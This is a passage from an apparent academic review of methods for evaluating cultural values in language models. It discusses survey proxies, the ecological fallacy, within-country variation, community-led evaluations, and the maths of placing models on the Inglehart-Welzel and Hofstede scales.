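The anthropologist Clifford Geertz described culture as "webs of significance" that people have spun themselves. In 1973 he used an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to explain how to study these webs. Three boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, another is winking at a friend, and the third is parodying the wink. A camera would record the same movement each time. A thin description reports the movement, while a thick description explains what each boy was doing and how the others understood it. In Adilazuarda and colleagues' 2024 survey, a thin description gives an outsider's view of what people believe or do, and a thick one includes their own explanations.

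Survey answers are thin in this sense. Suppose two women agree that children suffer when their mother works for pay. One thinks small children need their mother at home. The other thinks mothers should have careers, but that in her town only the poorest mothers work and their children have nobody to look after them. Their survey answers are identical. An evaluator would have to interview the women to discover the difference. To test a model, the evaluator might ask it to interpret the women's remarks and then ask the women to judge the interpretation.

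AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, want evaluations to move in this direction. They object that value surveys make groups look more coherent and sharply bounded than they are, hiding disagreements within groups and changes over time. They also draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who saw culture as something people perform with one another rather than something each person has. But they accept that surveys, unlike interviews, allow large-scale comparisons. Thick descriptions also depend on who writes them. Some later anthropologists concluded that no objective account of a culture is possible, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rank models.

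A prompt cannot replace fieldwork. The 2024 study of Egyptians and Americans introduced "anthropological prompting", which tells a model to reason as though it had done long fieldwork among the people in question. The instructions distinguish insiders' from outsiders' perspectives and mention how personal experience shapes people's views. But no fieldwork takes place, and the score still depends on whether the model picks the same option as a survey respondent.

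### The ecological fallacy

Country averages encourage the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of groups is true of the people in them. Suppose three people in each of three countries rate the importance of ambition and of leisure from 1 to 10.

| Country | Each person's ratings (ambition, leisure) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| B | (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4) | (5, 5) |
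| C | (7, 9), (8, 8), (9, 7) | (8, 8) |

Countries that value ambition more also value leisure more, with a correlation of +1 between the averages. Within each country, people who value ambition more value leisure less, with a correlation of −1. Someone who saw only the averages would expect the person in country B who values ambition most to also value leisure most, but she values it least.

Hofstede answered critics by insisting that his model applies only to nations. He also stressed that comparisons need matched samples, meaning similar kinds of people in every country. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) objects to a more extreme version of the fallacy, in which researchers assume that national culture determines what individuals do, with no role for other influences or choice.

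A language model is not a nation, so Hofstede's own rule forbids giving it a score on his dimensions. The invented countries show how such a score can mislead. Suppose a model rates ambition 9 and leisure 1. A researcher pools the nine people and runs a principal component analysis, the method Tao and colleagues used to build their map. The two ratings correlate at +0.80 across all nine people, so the main axis adds them together. The model and every person in B have a total of 10, so the main axis puts the model in the same place as B, although nobody in B gives answers close to the model's.

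A second axis would show the mismatch in this example, because two axes are enough to plot answers to two questions. The real map has only two axes for ten questions, so a model can appear right beside a country even if its combination of answers is rare among that country's people.

There are two sensible ways to interpret such a score. The evaluator can treat the model as one respondent and compare it with individuals, for example by asking what share of Finns are farther from the Finnish average than the model is. *Cultural Normativity Index* (Vader, 2025) develops a measure of this kind for people, based on how closely someone's beliefs, values and personality match those of their society. The evaluator can also have the model answer as many different people and average the results, so that the score describes a simulated population. Asking a model the same question a thousand times without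 a persona does neither, because it yields a thousand answers from one respondent, and their spread reflects randomness in how the model picks words.

### How much values vary within countries

How well a national average represents a culture depends partly on how much people in the same country differ. Statisticians divide the variation in people's answers into a part between countries and a part within them. When the American and Iraqi samples are given equal weight, about 20% of the variation in answers to the item on working mothers is between the two countries and 80% is within them.

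Even when country accounts for a modest share of the variation, such as this 20%, two countries' averages can differ a great deal. Among those who answered, 20% of the Americans and 64% of the Iraqis agreed or strongly agreed. Someone guessing from this one answer whether a respondent was American or Iraqi would be right 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's dimensions or similar ones. They also report the figure Hofstede found in his own data. *Sharing the Same Political Ideology Yet Endorsing Different Values* (Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock, 2019) analysed Schwartz's ten values separately for the political left, centre and right, using a survey of 40,185 people in 20 European countries and Israel. The broadest study, *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025), used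 243 World Values Survey variables from 59 countries.

| Source | What it measured | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's own figure | Survey answers about work | 4.2% |
| Hanel and colleagues | Ten values, average by political group | 8–11% |
| Taras and colleagues | Four Hofstede dimensions | 16–21% |
| Palikot and colleagues | Science and technology | 9% |
| Palikot and colleagues | Religion | 26% |
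| Palikot and colleagues | Sexuality | 31% |

The figures from Taras and colleagues are not quite comparable with the others, because each data point is a sample average rather than one person's answer. Averaging removes much of the difference between individuals, so the share for individuals is probably lower than 16–21%.

Palikot and colleagues found that opinions about religion and sexuality depend heavily on country, while the importance of family hardly varies. The Inglehart-Welzel map's indicators include items on God and homosexuality, so it draws on subjects where countries differ unusually strongly. A model's position on the map is therefore weak evidence of its values on subjects where countries differ less. Even for religion and sexuality, most of the variation is within countries.

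Occupation can also explain some values better than country does. When Taras and colleagues sorted their samples into seven occupational groups, occupation accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, far more than country did. For masculinity, occupation accounted for 12.8% of the variation and country for 18.5%. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. They don't extend this claim to language, food or traditions, for which country may be the best grouping.

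The best-known defence of national culture is Minkov and Hofstede's *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (2012). They used a clustering program to group 299 regions in 28 countries by their average answers to World Values Survey questions. Regions of the same country mostly ended up together, which should not happen if national culture is an illusion. In sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew many of the borders, 58 of 64 regions clustered with the rest of their country.

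This result is compatible with large differences inside countries. If one repeatedly picked 100 Iraqi respondents at random and averaged their answers about working mothers, nearly all the averages would be within about 0.2 of 2.13. Averages for groups of 100 Americans would be similarly close to 3.02. A clustering program would separate the groups by country almost perfectly, even though a fifth of the Americans agree with the statement and over a third of the Iraqis don't. Minkov and Hofstede showed that average answers differ by nation, which is a weaker claim than that people of the same nation share values.

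The use of regions may also have made clustering by country more likely. van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, points out that if two very different ethnic groups are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will have the same average and the difference between the groups will disappear. He repeated the analysis with 187 ethnolinguistic groups from 26 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, using a different survey, the Afrobarometer. Only 67% clustered by country, compared with 91% of Minkov and Hofstede's African regions. All nine groups from Botswana were in the same cluster, while Zambia's four groups were in four different ones. Some of the drop may be due to the Afrobarometer's questions, which are mainly about democracy and government.

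Regions can pass a similar test. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* analysed data from 18,768 respondents in 60 Russian regions and found a dimension of individualism much like the one that separates nations. Culture can also differ between groups that cut across regions. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it. African Americans resembled both groups, which a single American average would have hidden.

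Researchers still have good reasons to use countries, because schools, laws, much of the media and most of the available data are national. But Taras and colleagues complain that researchers routinely add a paragraph admitting the limits of national scores and then use them as before. Researchers who study language models now do the same. A national average can support the claim that a model's default answers are closer to Finland's than to Jordan's, but not a claim about what an individual Jordanian user believes.

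### Membership or resemblance

The 2024 study of Egyptians and Americans counts language models among the "agential members" of a society because models learn from people and people learn from models. Influence in both directions seems too weak a test of membership. A foreign film studio that studies its Egyptian audience learns from Egyptians and influences them, but nobody would call it a member of Egyptian society.

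If culture is a way of life, its members are the people who live it. They eat the food, keep the holidays and face disapproval when they break the rules. Most of these are things a model can describe but not do. But greetings, jokes and forms of address are also part of a way of life, and a chatbot does take part in these, since it has to address its users in some way.

Survey researchers decide who lives in a country before they calculate its average scores, so a Finn with very unusual values is still a Finn. GPT-4o's default answers may be closer to the Finnish average than most Finns' answers are, but being close to the average does not make the model Finnish. If researchers counted models as part of a population, they would also have to decide whether a model holding a million conversations counts once or a million times.

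Under the agreement account, whether a model can belong to a group depends on how the researcher defines the groups. If she starts with Iraqis, a model can only resemble them. If she sorts respondents purely by their answers, as Desmet and colleagues do, a model whose answers fit a group belongs to it in the same sense as the people do, because membership requires only similar answers.

Shared meanings are the hardest case. Geertz held that meaning is public. A wink works because both people know the code, whatever else they are thinking. A model that recognises a wink in a story, explains it and writes a fitting reply appears to know the code too, and Goffman's view implies that a chatbot in conversation is already performing. But an anthropologist can learn to read winks without becoming a member of the group she studies. Thick description also relies on participants' own accounts of what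 they are doing, whereas GPT-4's remark that an artificial intelligence does not need leisure is an outsider's explanation.

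## What published evaluations use in place of a definition

An evaluator who treats culture as a property of groups should say what the members of a group have in common. But most researchers who test language models choose a data set, such as questions about Indonesian food, and leave readers to infer from it what they mean by culture. Several reviews have recorded how often this happens and what researchers use in place of a definition.

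### What the reviews found

For a 2024 survey, Adilazuarda and colleagues searched research archives for terms such as "culture", "norms" and "values", then filtered the results by hand. They kept 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 and planned to label each one by its definition of culture. They report that no paper defined culture explicitly, though elsewhere in the survey they write that some papers use "very high-level definitions", such as a group's way of life. These were too vague to sort the papers by, so they instead labelled the data each paper used as a proxy for culture.

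Published evaluations use two types of proxy in place of a definition of culture. A demographic proxy identifies whose culture a study is about, for example by country, language, religion or age. A semantic proxy identifies the subject matter, such as food, kinship terms or values. A test on Indonesian festivals uses both, with Indonesia as the demographic proxy and festivals as the semantic one.

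Region was the demographic proxy in 37 papers, language in 35 and both in 17. Adilazuarda and colleagues don't say whether the first two counts include the 17. If they do, about 61% of the papers relied on region, language or both, and if they don't, nearly all did. Of the 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 studied emotions and values, partly because the World Values Survey and similar questionnaires were ready to use. Adilazuarda and colleagues add that the choice of groups follows Western debates about diversity, so researchers often study race and gender but rarely caste.

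Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed the limitations sections of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024, 36% of which used nationality as a proxy for culture. Researchers conceded in 40% of the papers that they had covered only a few cultures, in 28% that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within groups, in 14% that they might have collected stereotypes as if they were knowledge, and in 12% that their data could not reflect cultural change. The true rates of these faults are probably higher than these percentages, since a paper can have any of them without mentioning it.

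In 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues reviewed 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test items for comparing models) and sorted them by how each one frames culture. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented to show how the approach to one subject would differ across the four framings.

| Framing | What culture is | A possible test about working mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts, traditions and symbols | How long is paid maternity leave in Iraq? |
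| Preference | Shared attitudes, often taken from surveys | Do children suffer when their mother works for pay? |
| Dynamics | Something people do in particular situations | A mother gets home late and her mother-in-law says, "You must be tired." What might she mean? |
| Bias | Stereotypes about groups | Does the model assume that an Iraqi mother in a story has no job? |

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that most prominent benchmarks frame culture as knowledge or preference, which are the easiest to score. But a model that knows Iraqi employment law perfectly could still misunderstand an Iraqi mother-in-law.

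AlKhamissi and colleagues also marked each benchmark for six design flaws. Of the 21 entries in their table, 16 let a few annotators stand for a whole group and six treat countries as cultures. They picked the benchmarks by hand, so these counts are not estimates of how common the flaws are in general. Some of the marks are debatable. For example, NormAd tests etiquette in 75 countries, but they did not mark it for treating countries as cultures.

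### Attempts to supply a definition

Recent reviews have tried to supply the missing definition. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) starts from definitions in anthropology and psychology. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) gives its own definition of culture, the "collective ideas, shared language, and social practices" that emerge and evolve through human interaction within a society.

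Like the transmission definition, this definition mentions social interaction, but it covers less. The ideas must be collective, so a belief that one woman learned from her mother and shares with nobody else would not count. The interactions must also be human, which seems to exclude a norm that models developed among themselves.

Liu and colleagues divide culture into three branches:

- **Ideational:** concepts, knowledge, values, norms and morals, and artefacts such as poems.
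- **Linguistic:** dialects, and styles such as formal speech or slang.
- **Social:** relationships, context, communicative goals and demographics.

They used this taxonomy to sort work from a survey of 127 publications. Their table of data sets and other resources lists 19 papers under norms and morals but only three under communicative goals, such as apologising or persuading. The taxonomy is therefore useful for finding neglected subjects, but it is harder to apply to a single survey item. For example, "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer" is literally a claim about what happens to children, which would make it knowledge or a mistaken belief. But researchers use it to measure values, and a respondent may also read it as a question about how mothers should behave.

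Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, instead define a culture as any intersection of demographic and semantic proxies, such as dog lovers from Albuquerque. This allows a very large number of cultures. Adilazuarda and colleagues list eight demographic attributes and 21 semantic domains. Combining one or more of the attributes with one domain gives 5,355 types of culture, before anyone chooses a particular country, religion or age.

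Saha and colleagues conclude that adding more test sets will never be enough, because there will always be users from cultures that nobody has tested. They would rather test whether a model recognises when a culture is unfamiliar, asks for clarification and learns quickly. This seems a sensible goal for a chatbot. Their definition of culture, however, makes it hard to criticise a proxy, because if Iraqi answers about family values are by definition a culture, nobody can object that they are a poor measure of one.

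### When the stated definition and the measurement differ

Some evaluators define culture but then measure something else. Tao and colleagues describe it as a way of life that is "learned by its members and passed down from generation to generation", which combines a group-level account with the transmission definition. But they measure it with ten survey items, averaged for each of 107 countries and territories. These items cover little of a way of life, and the method does not test whether it is learned.

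Using the survey to describe Finland is reasonable, because Finns learned many of their values from older Finns and the survey records the result. Tao and colleagues could defend the sentence on those grounds, as a description of people, but the defence doesn't apply to a model that merely gives similar answers.

Luther and Brown (2025) begin *The American Ghost in the Machine* with the even broader statement that culture "dictates how we perceive and respond to everyday interactions". They then test eight models with a questionnaire based on Hofstede's dimensions, not in everyday interactions, and compare the models' scores with those of countries.

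*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) shows that a definition can guide the choice of method. It describes culture as a system of meanings, values and practices that a group shares, then applies cultural consensus theory to ten models and to people in ten countries. This technique from anthropology treats culture as shared expectations and scores how well each individual knows them.

| Study | What it says culture is | What it measures |
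|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | A way of life, learned and passed down | Country averages on ten survey items |
| Luther and Brown | What governs people's everyday perceptions and responses | Scores on Hofstede's dimensions |
| Xu and colleagues | A way of life, including food and clothing | Matches with each country's most popular survey answers |
| *Carefully Considering Culture* | Meanings, values and practices that a group shares | Consensus, and each individual's knowledge of it |

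### The case for proxies

Adilazuarda and colleagues criticize the papers they reviewed but call the use of proxies a "wholly sensible strategy". They doubt that anyone can write a single, usable definition of culture. They also point out that most of these researchers want to show that models serve some people worse than others, and a proxy is often enough for that. If a model answers questions about American dishes much better than questions about Indonesian ones, it serves an Indonesian cook worse, however culture is defined. They accept that contrasting Indonesia with "the West" is poor sociology, since the West contains many cultures too. They recommend that researchers keep using proxies but state which ones they use.

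This defence works well for knowledge, because a model that cannot identify a common Indonesian dish has a gap on anyone's definition of culture. It works less well for values. If a model's answer about working mothers differs from that of most Iraqis, the answer is not obviously a mistake, and many Iraqis would agree with it. A researcher who calls the difference a bias needs to explain why the model should match the Iraqi average. That requires some account of what the average represents, which naming the proxy does not provide.

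Naming the measure used in place of a definition of culture would prevent some misunderstandings. For example, readers can check the claim that "GPT-4o's answers to ten survey items are close to the Finnish average", while "GPT-4o has Finnish cultural values" suggests much more on the same evidence.

### Whether text about a group can reveal its culture

Some researchers collect cultural facts automatically from websites and social media, which is cheaper than surveying people. Zhou and colleagues argue that this method can find only stereotypes. They base this argument on indexicality, an idea from linguistics about how a form, such as a word or an accent, comes to signal a social identity.

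In the American Midwest, people often call a fizzy drink "pop", while other Americans say "soda", so someone who orders a pop gives a clue to where she comes from, whether or not she intends to. Linguists call this a first-order index. Once people notice the pattern and talk about it, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes something Americans know about Midwesterners. This is a higher-order index, and someone can learn it without ever meeting a Midwesterner.

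Systems that mine text for cultural facts produce statements of the form "in this group, people widely accept this belief" from text in which people discuss the group. If someone posts that Midwesterners say "pop", the post is direct evidence of what that person believes about Midwesterners, but only indirect evidence of how Midwesterners talk. The sociolinguist William Labov defined a stereotype as a linguistic form that people comment on. By that definition, everything these systems collect is a stereotype, and they miss any habit that nobody has mentioned.

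The beliefs can also persist after the facts change. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Pittsburgh, whose people have a reputation for being unpretentious and fond of sport. The reputation comes from the immigrant working class of an industrial city, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

The conclusion is less damning than it sounds, because a stereotype in Labov's sense can be broadly true and harmless, as "Midwesterners say pop" is. Zhou and colleagues accept that mined facts can be useful, since higher-order associations develop from first-order ones. Their argument does establish that a mined statement needs checking against what members of the group do or say, because readers can't tell from the statement alone whether it is accurate, exaggerated or out of date.

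The argument also applies only to text about a group. A researcher who counted "pop" and "soda" in posts written in Chicago and Boston would be studying the first-order pattern directly. It doesn't apply to survey answers either, because a respondent asked about working mothers gives her own view and does not describe her compatriots. Language models learn from text written by a group as well as text about it, so when a model answers as an Iraqi, its answer doesn't show whether it draws on what Iraqis have written or on what other people have written about them.

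Under the transmission definition, a stereotype is as cultural as any other belief that people learn from one another. The error is to attribute it to the people it describes rather than the people who hold it. For example, a data set of mined claims about Iraqi families could be a good record of the culture of people who write about Iraq online.

### Localisation

Zhou and colleagues think much current research would do better to aim for localisation, which means adapting a product to particular users and a particular task. Software companies have done this for decades by translating menus and changing date formats. A developer who localises a language model has to decide who will use it, for what, and how it should behave. A shopping assistant should not buy food that breaks its user's religious rules, and an image generator should show the local currency. For a health chatbot, the most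 important difference between users may be how much they know about medicine, in which case nationality would be the wrong proxy.

The developer still has to decide whom to serve. A website that offers a "Spanish" version rarely lets users choose a regional variety, and Zhou and colleagues regard this as both an ideological and a practical choice. They think one advantage of localisation is that developers have to make such choices openly.

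Localisation is most helpful when the developer knows her users and there is a right answer, as there is for currency. The makers of a general-purpose chatbot can't list their users in advance, and questions about values may have no right answer even when the developer knows her users. Suppose she adapts a chatbot for Iraq, where most survey respondents agreed with the statement about working mothers. If an Iraqi mother asks whether she should take a job, the developer must decide whether the chatbot should repeat the majority view, challenge it or avoid the subject. Choosing to localise the chatbot doesn't settle this. Localisation also can't replace research on whose values a model's default answers resemble, because that research isn't about any one product.

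### Asking members what matters

Researchers can also let members of a culture decide what an evaluation should cover. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries and asked them to choose the three types of identity most important to their culture from a list of 19. Religion or tradition came first (48%), followed by family (39%) and nationality (36%). In Indonesia 74% chose ethnicity or tribe, compared with 12% in Italy. These results suggest that many people don't think first of country, the usual proxy, when they think about their culture.

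*Cultural Authenticity* uses answers from nine of these countries to test models. Respondents had described in their own words the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted their answers into 11 facets, such as cuisine, architecture and values, and the researchers calculated each facet's share for every country. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to 85 prompts about each country's culture, five times per prompt. An automatic rater recorded which facets each response mentioned. If Italians devoted 11% of their answers to cuisine, a model that matched their priorities would devote roughly 11% of its answers to cuisine too.

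GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less well in countries culturally more distant from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. All three models tended to cover every facet, whereas people concentrated on a few. The three models made almost the same errors, with correlations of about 0.97 between any two. *Cultural Authenticity* attributes this to a shared bias that comes from how developers train the models.

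The correlation is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it appears, because each error is the model's percentage minus the human percentage, so the same human figures enter into every model's errors. Those figures vary widely, from an average of 45% for architecture and physical spaces to 0.5% for sport. With these average human figures, if two models mentioned all 11 facets about equally often, apart from random differences of around two percentage points that were unrelated between the models, their errors would still correlate at about 0.97. The models may well share a bias, but the correlation would be high even if they shared only a tendency to mention every facet about equally often.

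The human figures are also questionable. *Cultural Authenticity* concludes that models neglect people's "value-based priorities", yet values, norms, beliefs and morality account for less than 7% of what people mentioned. Architecture's large lead may be due partly to the question, which mentions artefacts first, and partly to the labelling. One Japanese respondent listed shrines, temples, visits to graves and several festivals. This answer received four labels, including architecture but not religious rituals. In a check of 258 labelled answers, 97% of the labels were correct, but the check would not have detected missing labels.

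The sample also underrepresents older people. About 80% of the Japanese respondents were under 35, and none of the Indonesians were over 44. Van Liemt and colleagues weighted the answers to reflect each population, but weighting cannot represent an age group with no respondents.

Members may also describe their culture much as outsiders do. One French respondent listed bread, wine, cheese, berets, sailor tops, moustaches and a tendency to complain, which are all stereotypes by Labov's definition. Even a perfect list of important facets would show only which subjects people care about. We could learn from it that Brazilians consider values important, but not which values they hold.

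### Members as question writers

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) had nine Portuguese students aged 19 to 25 write questions about their own culture, and deliberately let the students decide what counted. The resulting test has 327 questions in European Portuguese. The questions, such as "Who was the first king?", avoid naming Portugal because people talking to a chatbot do not usually say which country they mean.

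Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% of the questions correctly. When Branco and colleagues added an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture, its score rose to 78%. The model scored 55% with or without the instruction on 232 questions adapted from an older benchmark, whose questions often name the country. So it could answer many of the questions in the new set, but did not by default interpret questions in European Portuguese as being about Portugal. A test that names the country can't detect this, just as a prompt that tells a model to answer as a Finn can't reveal its default answers.

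Branco and colleagues also report that their questions are better at distinguishing specialised models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for Portuguese beat the original by 14 percentage points on the new set, but by less than two on the older one. This helps anyone choosing a model for Portuguese users. The generally lower scores on the new set are less informative, because the guidelines told the students to prefer questions that ChatGPT gets wrong.

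The students were also limited to factual questions with a single short answer that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal would know. These rules make automatic scoring possible, but they exclude everything Portuguese people disagree about, including most questions about values.

### Thick evaluation and its cost

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) gave members of a culture more control. They studied images rather than text. First, 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India wrote prompts for pictures of their own cultures, such as Punjabi women in front of a famous mosque in Lahore. Each participant commented alone on the pictures the model produced, then discussed them with other participants in workshops of about four hours. The researchers left "good representation" undefined because they wanted to find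 out what participants meant by it.

Qadri and colleagues found five kinds of judgement in the comments:

- **Incorrectness.** The picture gets a physical thing wrong, such as the shape of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- **Missingness.** Familiar things are absent. One Sri Lankan noticed that the pictures never included railway stations or beaches.
- **Specificity.** The details belong to another group, such as a sari in the style of a different region.
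- **Coherence.** The elements do not fit together. A Pakistani participant objected to women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, because women go there to protest.
- **Connotation.** The picture suggests something unwelcome. Participants in Pakistan disliked seeing a beard on every man, since it matched a Western stereotype.

Someone could check a picture of the Lotus Tower against a photograph, but the other judgements need local knowledge, and participants sometimes disagreed about them. Some Pakistanis wanted images of modern life to counter stereotypes, while others wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in. An average rating would have hidden this disagreement, but in the workshop participants explained their reasons.

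The same distinctions could apply to a chatbot's advice to a working mother. The advice might state the law correctly but leave out the grandmother who looks after the children, or imply that the family is backward. But Qadri and colleagues leave open how their method should change for text. They also acknowledge that the method takes time, is hard to scale up and was not meant to produce findings that hold elsewhere. The workshops involved 37 people, whereas the automatic rater in *Cultural Authenticity* processed 11,475 responses.

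*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) argues that cultural alignment exists only in individual interactions, because the same reply can suit one user's situation and not another's. If so, a single score for a model makes little sense, and evaluators should use ethnographic methods, such as observing how people use a chatbot in real life. This is a good reason not to trust one number, but summaries can still be useful. A hospital can learn something about a doctor's manner by asking many patients, even though it suits some better than others, and a company choosing between two models needs a similar kind of comparison.

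Some researchers try to test more material while still relying on the judgement of a culture's members. For *TALES* (2025), people from across India helped build a taxonomy of how model-written stories misrepresent their cultures, and expert annotators then applied it to a larger set of stories. The study found that models can answer a direct question about a custom and still get it wrong in a story. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) also has community members set the criteria. It suggests that future projects could collect their views without a live meeting, or give them tools for designing automatic raters.

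An automatic rater can apply a written rubric to thousands of outputs, but people must first put their judgement into words. When asked why a picture was wrong, several of Qadri and colleagues' participants could say only that it had "a vibe". Evaluators could ask members of the culture to rate a sample of the same outputs without the rubric, then compare the two sets of ratings to see what the rubric missed.

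## Comparing model answers with national surveys

Few evaluators can hold four-hour workshops in every country they study, so most use answers that survey researchers have already collected. They ask a model the same questions and calculate which country's answers are most similar to the model's. This turns a group-level account of culture into a number, but the calculation involves several choices, some of which affect which country is closest.

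### Choosing questions and collecting answers

Tao and colleagues used only the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. *LLMs and Cultural Values* combined 39 items from the World Values Survey (WVS) with all 24 from a questionnaire by Hofstede. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 questions, 2,203 of them from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and the rest from the WVS.

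The choice of questions limits what a score measures. *LLMs and Cultural Values* deliberately included ten ethical questions on which countries differ widely. It left some other questions, such as the importance of family, out of its main comparison because people nearly everywhere answer them the same way. A score based on the remaining questions reflects where countries disagree and leaves out most of what they share.

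Some countries also lack answers to some questions. Tao and colleagues had to exclude Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each had no valid survey answers to at least one of the ten questions. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) point out in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* that such gaps are concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. The models' answers are usually furthest from those of religious societies, so excluding these countries probably makes the models look closer to the world's population than they are.

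The same survey question can be worded differently in different countries. The English WVS asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that the German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage. Some of the difference between German and Egyptian answers to this question may therefore come from the wording.

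The evaluator next has to get the model to answer on the survey's scale. Tao and colleagues told it to answer with a number and no reasons, then averaged the results over their ten prompt wordings. *LLMs and Cultural Values* ran each prompt 12 times and coded the written replies, counting "between 5 and 7" as 6 and refusals as missing.

Durmus and colleagues instead recorded the probability the model assigned to each option before it wrote anything. This gives a distribution from a single question, but the distribution may not match the model's written answers. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites research in which the most likely option and the written answer differed more than half the time for some models.

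### Placing a model on the map

To put a model on the Inglehart-Welzel map, Tao and colleagues first expressed each answer relative to human answers. If a model's answer to question $i$ is $x_i$, and people's answers have mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the standardised answer is

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They then multiplied the ten standardised answers by weights from a principal component analysis of 393,536 survey responses and added them up, once for each axis. Finally, they rescaled the two sums to the units of the published map:

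$$X=1.81\,PC_1+0.38\qquad Y=1.61\,PC_2-0.01$$

$X$ runs from survival to self-expression values, and $Y$ runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), the questions for $X$ include ones about happiness, trust, petitions and homosexuality, and the questions for $Y$ include ones about God, abortion and whether children should learn obedience or independence.

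The distance between two points is then ordinary geometry. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39). The models are 2.38 apart on one axis and 0.21 on the other, so the distance is

$$\sqrt{2.38^2+0.21^2}\approx 2.39$$

Distances from different studies are not always comparable. Nguyen and Ahmad standardised the averages of 88 countries, whereas Tao and colleagues standardised individual people's answers. National averages vary less than individual answers, so the same model answer looks more extreme when compared with the averages. Daryani and colleagues gave every component of an axis equal weight instead of estimating the weights.

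A researcher can also keep the axes and replace the survey questions. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a series of short scenarios, each with a choice between two legitimate courses of action. A model's position on each axis is the share of its choices that fall on one side. The scenarios are closer than survey questions to how people use a chatbot, and they allow comparisons between models. To compare a model with Finland, however, researchers would have to give the same scenarios to Finns.

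### Hofstede's questionnaire

Hofstede's Values Survey Module has 24 questions with five answer options each. Four questions go into each of six dimensions, which are the original four plus long-term orientation and indulgence. For individualism, the 2013 version asks how important certain things would be in an ideal job, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). The formula is

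$$\mathrm{IDV}=35\,(m_{\text{security}}-m_{\text{time}})+35\,(m_{\text{respect}}-m_{\text{interest}})+C$$

where the four values of $m$ are average ratings for job security, time for personal life, a job that family and friends respect, and interesting work. $C$ is a constant that researchers choose so that scores fall between 0 and 100.

A model that rates personal time and interesting work 1, security 2 and respect 3 has an individualism score of 105 plus $C$. Hofstede's published scores are 91 for the United States, 80 for the Netherlands and 48 for India. If $C$ is 0, the model is more individualist than all three. If $C$ is −25, it matches the Netherlands, and if $C$ is −57, it matches India. The constants behind the published scores are not public, so *LLMs and Cultural Values* compared only the relative positions of countries, never a model's score with a country's.

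The formula is also badly suited to a single respondent. If the model changed one of these ratings by one step, its score would move by 35 points, more than the 24-point gap between the United States and Germany. A national average rarely moves that far because it combines many people's ratings. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models' scores ranged so widely that no single constant could have brought them all between 0 and 100.

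### Averages and whole distributions

Both the map and Hofstede's module reduce a country to averages, which can make very different countries look identical. Suppose people in two countries rate whether divorce is justifiable on a scale from 1 to 10. In country A, half the people answer 1 and half answer 10. In country B, half answer 5 and half answer 6. Both averages are 5.5. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 half the time has the same average as both countries, but nobody in A gives either of its answers.

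Durmus and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions. They use Jensen-Shannon distance, which *CultureBank* (2024) defines as

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the model's and the country's distributions, and $M$ is their average. $D(P\,\|\,M)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all options of $P(o)\log_2\frac{P(o)}{M(o)}$. It measures how badly $M$ predicts answers that follow $P$. As *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) notes, the distance is the same in both directions and lies between 0 and 1. Durmus and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a similarity, then average the similarities over all questions.

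The table compares this measure with Wasserstein distance, the average number of points answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Where a model gives two answers, it gives each half the time.

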